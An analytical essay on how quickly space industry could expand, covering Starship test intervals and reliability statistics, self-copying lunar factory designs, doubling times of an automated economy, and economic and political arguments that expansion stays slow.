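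These dates limit the time that faster analysis could have saved. Before Flight 14, SpaceX finished its last major engine test on day 35 of 66. If AI had made everything after that test instant, the interval would have been 35 days, or 1.9 times shorter. Before Flight 13, 52 of the 63 days passed before the FAA closed its review. If AI had made all the analysis, repairs and review in that period instant, Flight 13 could have come after 11 days, almost six times sooner, but only if a rocket had already been waiting at the pad. A twofold speed-up seems the better guess for AI that helps only with analysis and paperwork. A sixfold speed-up would also require faster work on the hardware.

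### Why reliability takes many flights

Finding a flaw may take only one flight, but showing that a rocket rarely fails takes many. If each flight fails with probability p, the chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After such a run, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5% chance:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 flights without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

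| Goal | Highest acceptable failure rate | Flights needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% success | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| NASA's limit for losing a crew on a space station mission | 1 in 270 | 810 |
| One loss a year when flying daily | 1 in 365 | 1,100 |
| Somewhat like an airliner | 1 in a million | 3 million |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so meeting NASA's limit would then take nearly 1,300 flights. Even the 810 flights needed without a failure would take 129 years at the average interval between flights in 2026. They would take between five and six years at the 145 launches a year that the government now allows, and about nine months at the 1,095 a year in Forethought's slow scenario.

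Daily flights have to be reliable because the launch site is also the landing site. SpaceX's full request for Starbase includes 912 landings a year, according to the FAA's *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site*. A failure rate of 1% would mean about nine failed landings a year, some of which could damage a tower. To show with 95% confidence that failures would average no more than one a year, SpaceX would need about 2,700 landings in a row without a failure, which would take three years at the full rate. The number of landings needed is proportional to the landing rate, so this would take about three years at any rate.

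The Starship record is far too short for such claims. The ship has been caught successfully in its only attempt, which gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. It survived re-entry on all six flights from Flight 10 to Flight 15, which gives an upper bound of 39%. But that bound assumes that every flight tests the same rocket, and those flights used two versions. According to *SpaceX launches its biggest Starship mega rocket yet on test flight* (Dunn, 2026), the changes in Version 3 include a fuel line as big as a Falcon 9 booster. Each redesign makes the earlier flights less relevant, so improving a rocket quickly partly conflicts with establishing its reliability.

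SpaceX can fly cargo before finishing this count. It can launch its own satellites, accept some losses and treat every delivery as another trial. Only later passengers need the record, so this requirement is a much weaker obstacle to launching satellites or factory machines than to carrying people.

Engineers can also judge safety from evidence other than flights. NASA let astronauts fly on Crew Dragon after one uncrewed trip to orbit because it also had results from tests of the parts, the escape system and the Falcon 9 rocket. But such judgments can be wrong, as the loss of two Space Shuttles and their crews showed.

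Data on components accumulate faster than data on whole flights. Each Starship has 39 engines, so the four flights of 2026 gave 156 trials of an engine during ascent. Reports mention four early shutdowns, a rate of 2.6%, with an upper bound of about 6%. Starship reached its planned path despite each shutdown because it can fly with an engine out. Engineers can combine such rates to estimate the chance of losing the whole rocket, but they have to assume that engines fail independently, which was not true on Flight 12, when the booster lost many engines at once for a shared reason.

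### How AI could speed up the tests

Even if tests remain necessary, AI could help companies run more of them at once. SpaceX was already testing hardware for Flight 15 before Flight 14 flew, according to BASENOR's *Starship Flight 14 & 15*. Robots could build more factories, test stands and launch pads, which would allow even more tests in parallel. Parallel tests are as good as sequential ones for showing reliability, except that they reveal less about wear. For example, ten identical rockets that each fly 81 times without a failure provide as much evidence of reliability as one rocket that flies 810 times without a failure.

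Parallel tests help less with finding and fixing flaws. Suppose SpaceX launched every six days but still took 52 days to complete an investigation, as it did after Flight 12. Eight more rockets would fly before engineers confirmed the cause of a failure, and all eight might share the flaw. If AI cut the investigation to five days, engineers could correct the next rocket before it flew. Faster analysis is worth more when there are many rockets to test.

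AI could also learn more from each flight by comparing every sensor reading with the simulation within hours. It could suggest where to put the sensors, since it can't recover measurements that nobody took. Getting the hardware back would help as well, because engineers can examine every tile and weld on land. Flight 15 gave SpaceX its first chance to do this with a ship that had re-entered.

Test articles, the vehicles and parts built only for testing, could become cheaper and quicker to make. A company could then test a hundred printed engines to destruction instead of protecting three expensive ones. This approach suits small parts best, since a LEAP 71 engine fits on a workbench, while firing all 33 engines of a Starship booster requires a launch pad and hundreds of tonnes of propellant.

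Suppose a new rocket needs 20 rounds of flying and fixing before it works routinely. At the 58-day average of 2026, that would take a little over three years. Making each round twice as fast would cut this to about 19 months, and making each six times as fast would cut it to a little over six months. AI might also reduce the number of rounds by finding more flaws in simulation, which could save more time than making each round faster.

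### Signs that simulation is replacing tests

The most direct evidence would be accurate predictions published before a flight. If a company predicted the temperature of each part of the heat shield for a shape it had never flown, and the sensor readings matched to within a few percent, the company would have a good argument for flying fewer tests. Predicting the next flight of an unchanged ship would be much weaker evidence, because engineers can fit a model to the previous flight's data.

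Another sign would be companies dropping ground tests without having more failures. Before Flight 14, SpaceX still fired all six of the ship's engines for 60 seconds and all 33 of the booster's for 15 seconds (BASENOR, *Starship Booster 21 Fires All 33 Engines Ahead of Flight 14*, 2026). Fewer tests on a new design would be better evidence than fewer tests on a familiar rocket, where practice alone might have made them unnecessary, particularly if regulators and insurers accepted simulations instead.

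The first flights of new Starship versions allow a similar comparison. The first Starship lost both stages before they could separate. Version 2's first flight lost the ship but recovered the booster, and Version 3's lost the booster while the ship completed its flight. SpaceX is now developing Version 4. If it needs less ground testing than Version 3 and both stages work on its first flight, that would be some evidence that simulation is replacing tests, though SpaceX's added experience could also explain it.

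## Comparing launch from Earth with industry that builds itself in space

Nearly everything people have put in space was launched from Earth on a rocket. The alternative is to land a small set of machines on the Moon or an asteroid and have them build more machines from local material, which engineers call bootstrapping.

If rockets deliver L tonnes a year, then after t years they have delivered

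L × t.

A seed of S tonnes of machines that doubles every T years grows to

S × 2^(t/T).

When the seed catches up with the rockets depends mostly on T.

The second formula assumes that the machines can make all their own parts. A factory's closure is the share of those parts, by mass, that the machines can actually make from local material. At 90% closure, every tonne of new machines contains 100 kilograms of parts from Earth.

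### NASA's 100-tonne seed

In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a lunar factory that could copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) lists its components. Mining robots would dig up soil, a chemical plant would use acid to separate it into useful elements, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble the parts.

| Part of the seed | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Chemical plant | 15–76 |
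| Solar cells | 22 |
| Robots that melt soil into paving | 12 |
| Machines for making parts | 0.1–20 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Assembly, repair, transport, computers and navigation | 9–10 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The seed was supposed to make another 100 tonnes of machines in a year. The team chose both numbers as trial values, then checked roughly whether machines of about that mass could produce that much. The one-year doubling time is therefore an assumption that passed a crude check, and it should not be quoted as a result.

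It's also a working year, and the study's growth table allows two calendar years for each one, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle during the two-week lunar nights. With plain doubling, output passes 1.5 million tonnes a year after about 30 calendar years, including unpacking time.

The study also says output could reach a million tonnes a year in ten years. These are again working years, so it would take twenty calendar years. The estimate also assumes that all the factories work together on each new copy. N factories then finish the next one in 1/N of a working year, and it starts helping at once. The stock grows about 2.7-fold per working year instead of doubling, as with continuously compounded interest.

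### Why the last few percent are hard

Some elements are scarce on the Moon. The soil a factory must process to get enough of one element, per kilogram of new machines, is

O / (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the machines, I its share of the soil and E the fraction the plant recovers. In the study's data, lunar soil is 6.8% aluminum but only 14 parts per million copper. Suppose new machines are 10% aluminum and 1% copper, and the plant recovers 93% of each. Each kilogram of machines then takes 1.6 kilograms of soil for the aluminum and about 750 for the copper. That is a good reason to use aluminum wiring, and the NASA design did.

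The team calculated closure for three lists of materials. Full closure required about 3,000 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machines for a list of 84 elements based on American industry, but only 45 kilograms for the factory's own list of 18 elements. For all three lists, 2 to 14 kilograms were enough for 90% closure. Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that it may be cheaper to stop at 90% to 95% and import the rest, which they call "vitamin parts".

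Chips are hard for a different reason. They contain very little material, but making them takes a lot of equipment. NASA's team allowed between three and seven tonnes for all electronics production. Today a single machine for printing the most advanced chips weighs roughly 150 tonnes, more than the whole seed, and a chip factory needs many other machines. Simpler chips would take lighter equipment, but the robots would have to use slower computers.

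A factory needs energy and control as well as parts. The 1980 team thought people might have to run the factory from Earth at first. AI on the Moon could take over that job, but copper would still be scarce there.

### Starting with less than a full factory

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes landing machines that can't yet copy themselves. The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes five small excavators, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It makes crude machines that are 2.5 times as heavy as the originals because they are built from poor alloys. Later generations make better materials and a larger share of their own electronics, rising from 90% to 95%, 99% and finally 100%.

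In the slow version of their model, landing 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years is enough to reach full closure. The lunar industry then weighs 156 tonnes and has 60 humanoid robots. Landing 41 tonnes and running the factories at full capacity produces an industry of up to 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots.

These results move a lot with the inputs:

- If the factory has sunlight 40% of the time instead of 70%, the industry ends up more than ten times smaller.
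- If the robots take three times as long to assemble things, the mass to land rises from 41 to 83 tonnes, though a slower schedule would avoid this.
- At the printing speeds available when they wrote, each generation might take ten years.

The printers are an example of why speed matters so much. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour and has power 70% of the time needs about six months to print its own weight. (The paper gives three, apparently by mistake.) It also has to print parts for all the other machines. Metzger and colleagues would therefore use printers mainly to make molds, and cast most parts in metal.

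Cheap launch makes full closure much less urgent than it looked to Metzger and colleagues, even if the Moon never makes electronics. In their parts list, electronics are about 5% of the first set's mass. At that share, doubling an industry of one million tonnes would take 50,000 tonnes of electronics. Landing them would require launching about 250,000 tonnes to low Earth orbit, at five tonnes in orbit for each tonne landed. That would cost $2.5 trillion at the $10,000 per kilogram that Metzger and colleagues took as typical. At $100 per kilogram it would cost $25 billion, which an industry of that size could surely afford.

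They left out the cost of developing the machines and of paying people to operate them from Earth. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that developing the machines, along with a lunar outpost to support that work, would cost less than 30% of the civil space budgets of the International Space Station's partner countries. Those countries could afford this in principle, but they already use their budgets for other things.

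### Lunar propellant without self-copying machines

A lunar business could also make useful products without building machines on the Moon. In *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant*, Metzger (2023) looks at companies that build ice-mining equipment on Earth, land it on the Moon and operate it remotely. Payload can make up about 48% of the mass of a rocket going to geostationary orbit from the Moon, compared with 2% from Earth. Lunar propellant would therefore be competitive in that orbit if mining in the Moon's harsh environment raises costs by less than a factor of 24.

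The most important factor is how much propellant each kilogram of equipment makes before it wears out. Metzger uses figures on the order of 100 kilograms. One method, which heats the ice under a tent and collects the vapor, beats the break-even point about tenfold, even for customers in low Earth orbit. Strip mining is much closer to break-even. But the model assumes that the equipment performs as its designers hope, and most of it is at an early stage of development.

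Cheaper launch lowers the cost of propellant from Earth, which competes with lunar propellant, but it also lowers the cost of delivering the mining equipment. Metzger adds that SpaceX might buy lunar propellant even if it cost more than launching its own, because each rocket it didn't need for propellant could carry something more valuable.

This kind of mining multiplies what rockets deliver, perhaps by a lot, but it doesn't compound, because replacements for worn-out equipment have to be launched from Earth.

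### How fast an automated economy on Earth could double

No one has measured the doubling time of a lunar factory, so forecasters look at industry on Earth. Davidson and Hadshar made two estimates for Forethought, one from factory output and one from how soon a robot pays for itself, and both came to about a year. Damon Binder gets a similar answer from government tables of what each American industry buys from the others.

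Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that robots and AI do all the work, that production methods stay as they are, and (at first) that all output goes into growth. With only one industry, the calculation would be simple. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up a dollars of materials and d dollars of replacement equipment, and requires a stock of equipment worth b dollars. The fastest steady growth rate is then

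g = (1 − a − d) / b.

If a is 0.5, d is 0.1 and b is 0.5, g is 0.8. Since this growth compounds continuously, the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.8, or about ten months. Binder extends the calculation to about 400 industries at once and finds the highest rate at which they can all keep supplying one another. An economy growing that fast would make mostly machines, metals and buildings, and machinery's share of output would be 16 times today's.

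| Added assumption | Doubling time with factories staffed day and night | Doubling time if machines never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy get more expensive | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery take time | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

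The agreement between Binder and Forethought is weaker evidence than it seems, because Forethought thanks Binder for helping suggest its factory method and both rely on US government data about factories and equipment.

These speeds are also for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects today's economy to take several years to double the first time because it has few robots and machine tools. Electricity output would take about four years to double and two more to double again. An economy that ran on solar or nuclear power instead of fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one for each doubling.

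A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that advanced chip production might be the main bottleneck because it is complex and slow to expand. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that building more chip factories can make up for long lead times. But Binder hadn't studied chips separately, and the tables may hide a chip bottleneck by grouping chips into a larger industry.

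### The limit from energy payback

Better technology could make growth faster, and Binder has looked for a limit that would still apply. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to pay back its energy. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than the panels can pay for new ones:

g ≤ 1 / (energy payback time).

Binder estimates that an economy running on today's solar technology has a payback time of about 1.6 years, counting everything that goes into generating the power. Most of a panel's material helps it survive decades outdoors. Thin panels that only had to last a year, with storage and 1,000 kilometers of power lines, could have a payback time of about ten days. Counting the factories and the delays in supplying them, such a system could double in about 16 days.

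This limit applies only to energy. Robots and chips have longer supply chains and could easily be slower, and Binder doesn't claim to have worked out how much slower.

### What carries over to the Moon

The same reasoning applies to a lunar factory, which also grows at the rate its output exceeds its own needs. Sunlight is an advantage on the Moon. There are no clouds, and panels that follow the Sun would collect roughly two to four times as much energy a year as panels on Earth. They could also be very thin, because they wouldn't have to withstand rain or wind.

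Night is a bigger problem on the Moon than on Earth. Binder's solar case has batteries for four hours, but a lunar night lasts about 350 hours. A lunar factory could store an enormous amount of energy, shut down half the time, or sit near a pole, where Metzger and colleagues think it might have enough power 70% of the time. If a solar-powered economy would otherwise double in 1.5 to 2 years, running half the time would lengthen that to three to four years, and running at a polar site would lengthen it to between two and three.

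The Moon is a worse place for industry than the United States in other ways, and the tables can't show by how much. It has no air to cool a smelter, little carbon outside the polar ice, and no supplier who can deliver a missing bearing the next day.

The most fundamental difference is size. Binder's tables describe an economy that already has every industry, and they treat each one as freely scalable. But a chip plant can't be shrunk to a tiny fraction of its size to fit inside a 100-tonne factory, and even NASA's chemical plants were close to the smallest size that works. Freitas and Zachary (1981) write that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown", and it is still unknown today. Earth's doubling times therefore fit a million-tonne lunar industry much better than they fit the seed it grows from.

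### When the seed catches up

If rockets make 10,000 launches a year, as in Forethought's fast scenario, and each carries 150 tonnes, they deliver 1.5 million tonnes a year. A 100-tonne seed has to grow 15,000-fold to reach that mass, which takes about 14 doublings (log₂ 15,000). The table shows how many years this takes for different seeds, assuming full closure.

| Seed | Doubling every 6 months | Every year | Every 3 years | Every 5 years |
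|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 t | 9 | 17 | 52 | 86 |
| 100 t | 7 | 14 | 42 | 69 |
| 1,000 t | 5 | 11 | 32 | 53 |
| 10,000 t | 4 | 7 | 22 | 36 |

Doubling time matters far more than the size of the seed, but a fleet this large could launch a big seed quickly. Landing 10,000 tonnes requires putting about 50,000 tonnes in orbit, which takes 333 launches, or 12 days at this rate. If doubling takes three years, an industry that starts from a 10,000-tonne seed reaches any given size about 20 years sooner than one that starts from 100 tonnes.

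The table compares the seed with a single year of deliveries, but over the 14 years the rockets would have delivered 21 million tonnes in total. The seed passes the rockets' running total after about 18 years with one-year doublings and about 59 years with three-year doublings. If people want the machines on the Moon, only about a fifth of the mass in orbit gets there, so the seed overtakes the rockets sooner, after about 16 and 52 years respectively.

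The comparison so far holds the launch rate fixed, which biases it against rockets. An automated economy on Earth that doubled every year could presumably double its launches too. Starting from about 3,000 tonnes a year, launches would reach 1.5 million tonnes a year in nine years, five years before the 100-tonne seed weighed that much. If both kept doubling at the same rate, the seed's mass would never catch up with the mass launched each year.

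So bootstrapping overtakes launch from Earth only if machines in space double faster than launch capacity does, or if something stops launches from growing. Permits could stop that growth early. If the limit stayed at 57,600 tonnes a year, the amount allowed by SpaceX's full Texas request and the present Florida approvals, a 100-tonne seed would match it after about nine doublings. Without such a limit, launches could grow until gas supply and damage to the atmosphere constrained them, somewhere between a million and a billion tonnes a year.

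Growth could also speed up. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before technical progress doubles their growth rate. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in number, and the first doubling in number takes a year, all 14 take less than six years.

### Sending only what the Moon can't make

A lunar industry doesn't need full closure while rockets are still flying. If they land E tonnes of parts a year and closure is c, the industry can add at most

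E / (1 − c)

tonnes a year. The 10,000 launches could land about 300,000 tonnes, ignoring the weight of the landers.

| Closure | Parts landed per tonne of new machines | Most the industry can add in a year | Years until a 100-tonne seed reaches this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 kg | 3 million t | 15 |
| 96% | 40 kg | 7.5 million t | 16 |
| 99% | 10 kg | 30 million t | 18 |
| 99.9% | 1 kg | 300 million t | 22 |

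The last column assumes one doubling a year. At that rate, an industry with 90% closure grows as fast as one with 99.9% for the first 15 years, as long as the imports arrive on time. After that, it grows by a fixed amount each year unless it makes a larger share of its own parts or the rockets fly more often. It will also need to replace imported parts that fail, so the real limits are somewhat lower.

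Making most of each factory in space and shipping the rest from Earth seems the most sensible plan for the early decades, and it isn't new. A study in *Space Solar Power Review* analyzes a plan by the Space Studies Institute, a research group that promotes space manufacturing, in which 10% of the mass of each new factory comes from Earth.

Low closure can remove the advantage of building on the Moon, though. Each tonne landed there takes about five tonnes in low Earth orbit, so a lunar machine with 80% closure, which imports a fifth of its mass, requires about one tonne in low Earth orbit per tonne of machine. If the machine is wanted in low orbit, launching it whole from Earth takes no more mass.

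### Dismantling Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg take this reasoning furthest in *Eternity in six hours*, where they argue that a civilization able to use a whole star's energy could send probes to other galaxies fairly easily. In an early version of the paper, robots collect that energy by taking Mercury apart and turning it into a swarm of solar collectors, each of which powers more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that this would take 31 years.

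"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that turning a batch of rock into working collectors takes about five years, so only about six rounds fit into its 31-year timeline, and each must enlarge the swarm enormously. There is enough energy for that. Near Mercury, a square meter of collector receives about 9 kilowatts. If it weighs one kilogram, converts a third of the light, and spends a tenth of that power on launching, it can supply the energy to launch its own weight off the planet in about eight hours. Whether the swarm can grow fast enough then depends almost entirely on whether factories can keep up.

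In the simpler doubling model, a 100-tonne seed needs about 62 doublings to reach Mercury's mass. That would take about 62 years if it doubled every year, or about 185 years if it doubled every three years.

thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, calls the scheme "exploratory engineering", the study of things that physics may allow but nobody can build yet, and criticizes it over heat. A rough calculation supports the criticism. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If a tenth as much ended up as heat on the surface over 31 years, the ground would have to glow at about 2,300°C to get rid of it, and rock melts well below that. Keeping the surface near 700°C would stretch the work to more than a thousand years, unless the machines could send the heat away with the rock.

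Doubling times are a poor guide to what happens once an industry is large enough to heat the planet it is on.

### What people have demonstrated so far

The 1980 study proposed four stages of testing on Earth. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, and then assemble other products. In the third stage it would make the parts from metal bars and sheets, and in the fourth it would start from raw soil.

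Industry began working on the easier parts of self-replication long ago. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant, announced by the Japanese company FANUC in 1980, where robots would build other robots with only 100 people supervising. But such factories buy their motors, chips and metal. Nobody has yet demonstrated a set of machines that makes a working copy of itself from soil.

There has been more progress on separate steps. NASA and its partners tested equipment for extracting oxygen from volcanic soil in Hawaii in 2008 and 2010, according to Metzger and colleagues. They also field-tested small excavators and pavers, and used the results to estimate that the first set of excavators would weigh 0.35 tonnes. The 1980 design, which was for a larger factory, included 4.4 tonnes of mining robots. In 2023 Blue Origin reported making solar cells and wire from simulated lunar soil by passing an electric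 current through the molten material to separate oxygen from metals and silicon. These tests all took place on Earth, with people nearby who could fix the equipment.

SpaceX's plans in 2026 include factories on the Moon and an electromagnetic launcher to throw their products into space. Leaving the Moon requires a speed of about 2.4 kilometers per second. Cargo that can withstand 100 times the Earth's gravity could reach that speed on a track three kilometers long. Launching 1.5 million tonnes a year at 50% efficiency would take about 270 megawatts, less than one large data center uses. But SpaceX hasn't landed a Starship on the Moon yet, and the launcher would be useful only after a factory there starts making products.

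A company could settle much of the uncertainty with an experiment on Earth that would give the first measured value of T. It could supply a set of robots and machine tools with only metal stock and specified imported parts, and publish how many months they took to produce their own weight in working machines.

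## Weighing the arguments that expansion stays slow

People who expect slow expansion give four reasons, any of which could keep industry in space small even if all the engineering worked and machines there could double every year. They argue that capital will earn more on Earth, that the jobs AI can't do will hold back the rest of the economy, that governments will restrain one another, or that whoever controls the machines will want something other than expansion.

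### Capital may earn more on Earth

Palladium's *The Limits to Growth Are Interplanetary* argues that present fission technology could power growth for longer than anyone can forecast. Minerals look plentiful too. Binder points out that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow an automated economy. Only cheap oil would run short, after the economy had grown severalfold.

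While there is still room to grow on Earth, fast growth makes space a worse investment. If capital on Earth doubles every year, money tied up for three years in a lunar factory that isn't producing yet could have grown eightfold here. A boom might therefore draw investment away from space at first. For data centers, Forethought's researchers guess that transformative AI could bring the move to orbit forward, but also that pressure to grow quickly might favor burning oil and gas on Earth for a one-time boost, which would delay the move.

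The boost would be short. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) lists about 61,000 exajoules of remaining oil and gas, and the world uses 633 exajoules of energy a year. The remaining oil and gas would last about six years if they supplied all of the world's energy and energy use doubled every year.

For limits on yearly energy use, Nachtrieb and Smith calculate the time left as

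t = k / r,

where r is the growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by today's use. About 5.47 million exajoules of sunlight reach the Earth each year, so k is ln(5,470,000 / 633), or 9.1, which is about 13 doublings. The table gives the years until energy use reaches this and other limits.

| Limit | Doublings from today | At 2.3% a year | At 15% | At 30% | Doubling yearly |
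|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat of 1 watt per square meter | 4.7 | 140 | 23 | 12 | 5 |
| Solar farms on all habitable land | about 6 | 180 | 30 | 16 | 6 |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 13.1 | 400 | 65 | 35 | 13 |
| Enough waste heat to boil the oceans | 13.4 | 410 | 67 | 35 | 13 |

The 2.3% is the historical growth rate of energy use, a factor of ten per century. At that rate, as UC San Diego Today reports from work by the physicist Tom Murphy, energy use would pass the total sunlight reaching the Earth in 400 years. The 15% is the recent growth of data centers' electricity use. Since data centers used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, total energy use wouldn't grow that fast for decades unless AI sped up the rest of the economy too. (Smith works for Blue Origin, which would gain from a move to space, but the arithmetic is easy to check.)

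The land row uses Forethought's 50 to 100 square meters per kilowatt and the 100 million square kilometers of habitable land that *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites. The last row uses 220,000 terawatts of waste heat, which *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) calculates would bring the planet to 100°C. Naudé expects waste heat to reach that level about 26 years after a superintelligence raises economic growth to 35% a year, or 30 years if energy use grows slightly more slowly than the economy. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) finds that even 1% growth in energy use would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

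The heat limits apply mainly to nuclear power and to energy beamed from space, since solar farms on the ground add little heat and would run out of land first. More efficient machines would produce more before reaching any of these limits.

The main weakness of the economic argument is that it only limits space's share of the economy. If the economy grew 32-fold and people spent the same small fraction of it on launches, they would launch 32 times as much, or about 100,000 tonnes a year, even at today's prices. Launches could therefore grow this much even if space remained a poor investment for most capital.

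If most investors wait until heat or land becomes a problem, large-scale expansion comes 5 to 16 years later in an explosively growing economy, and more than a century later at historical growth rates. This delay doesn't depend on anyone's agreement, because a company that built in space early would earn less than its rivals unless it gained something else, such as a military advantage or the best sites on the Moon. Local permits could run out well before land does, which would shorten the delay.

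### Jobs that AI can't do

Most economists who study growth expect it to be far slower than yearly doublings. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A computer can invert a matrix instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up only once AI has automated the vast majority of the links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) concludes from this that the effects on growth will be modest in the medium term, even if AI keeps improving very fast.

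Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, support the argument with American data. For the same task, machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation has therefore raised output mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines, and the tasks left with people hold back total output. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes their results that output would be only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, and therefore expects growth of at least 30%.

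Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for how much a weak link costs. Suppose AI supplies unlimited amounts of every task except a share f that still needs people, and the workers it replaces move into those remaining tasks. Output is then multiplied by

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ),

where ρ is a negative number that measures how poorly one task can stand in for another. They consider ρ = −2 pessimistic. The table extends theirs with a row for 1% and a column for tasks that can't replace one another at all.

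| Share of tasks that still need people | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −2 | No substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 128 | 8 | 4 |
| 10% | 3,200 | 32 | 10 |
| 5% | 36,000 | 89 | 20 |
| 1% | 10 million | 1,000 | 100 |

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking AI's work is the last weak link, and that essential human oversight prevents runaway growth even if it is only 1% of the work. By this formula, output could still grow a hundredfold in the worst case, if enough people can retrain as checkers. That is between six and seven doublings, about as many as Earth's land would allow for solar farms. Binder makes the same point for a case where people still do one task in 20. Output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then AI could probably do the remaining tasks too.

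But the formula doesn't show how long this takes. A 32-fold increase means growth of 41% a year over ten years, or 9% a year over 40. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that automation could take long enough to prevent explosive growth, which they define as world output rising at least 30% a year. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth explodes despite the bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

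A lasting bottleneck is most likely in robotics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people stay necessary, even with unlimited computing, if some essential physical task is infinitely expensive to automate. The model assumes this infinite cost, and the assumption seems too strong for work that human bodies already do. A task with a high but finite automation cost would only cause a delay.

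Erdil and Besiroglu also consider whether an unforeseen bottleneck might keep economic growth from speeding up. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the age of farming, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, slow population growth. From that record alone, they estimate a 40% chance of another before growth speeds up tenfold, though they lower the estimate after considering energy, land and capital.

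"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" reviews nine objections to explosive growth. It gives five of them, including regulation and slow automation, a 10% to 33% chance each of preventing it, and the other four 1% to 10% each. If the objections were independent, multiplying the midpoints would leave about a one-in-four chance that none succeeds. The paper's estimate is higher, at about even odds of explosive growth if AGI arrives this century, because very capable AI would tend to overcome all the obstacles together. The case for explosive growth therefore depends a lot on how strongly the objections are correlated, which nobody has measured. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote the paper, put AGI about three decades away, which would delay expansion but not slow it once it began.

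The best reply is that GDP is the wrong measure of space expansion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that industry could expand physically even while services that are hard to automate take up a growing share of GDP. Launch has already grown much faster than the overall economy. A shortage of childcare workers wouldn't stop robots from building rockets, so a weak link matters for space only if it lies in the supply chain for rockets and factories, for example in chipmaking or in the human approval of each design.

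Binder's tables are less helpful on this question than they seem. Grilo (2026) objects in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that they show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. If Jones and Tonetti are right about factories as well as services, the delay is several decades. A dissenting company or country couldn't avoid the delay, because it would lack the necessary technology too.

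### Governments that restrain one another

A country that fears its rivals' satellites or lunar bases could refuse to license launches, agree with other countries to wait, or threaten whatever its rivals put up. Forethought estimates that the American cap on Starship launches would have to rise at least 35-fold before orbital data centers could provide a substantial share of the world's computing, and a less friendly administration might not allow that.

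Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation can hold back AI for decades, because the gains from using it are so large and the cost of training it keeps falling. They expect regulation to work something like nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They cite England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans.

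Binder applies the same reasoning to an automated economy, which a country could build almost anywhere. Even if the United States and China both chose not to build one, they would still have to stop everyone else. If production doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could be equivalent to a 30-year technological lead, and that authoritarian states might do better in an industrial race than in the race to AGI.

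These replies are weaker for space than for AI. Satellites that watch for rocket exhaust would detect a Starship launch, and few countries have large rockets, so an agreement to limit launches would be much easier to verify than one to limit AI. Countries may also lose little by waiting, because as long as capital earns more on Earth, staying out of space means giving up prestige and some military options but hardly any growth. Restraint should therefore be most stable early on and hardest to maintain once land or heat starts to limit growth on Earth.

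A hostile country could also slow others down by force. Destroying satellites one at a time would cost the attacker more than the victim, since Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars and a satellite a few million. But a country with little in orbit could threaten to scatter debris through a whole band of orbits, and past debris clouds have lasted for decades. In 2022 the United States stopped testing missiles that hit satellites, but wider arms control talks have mostly stalled. Debris would do the most harm to satellites that stay in those orbits. A ship bound for the Moon would face much less risk because it crosses them quickly.

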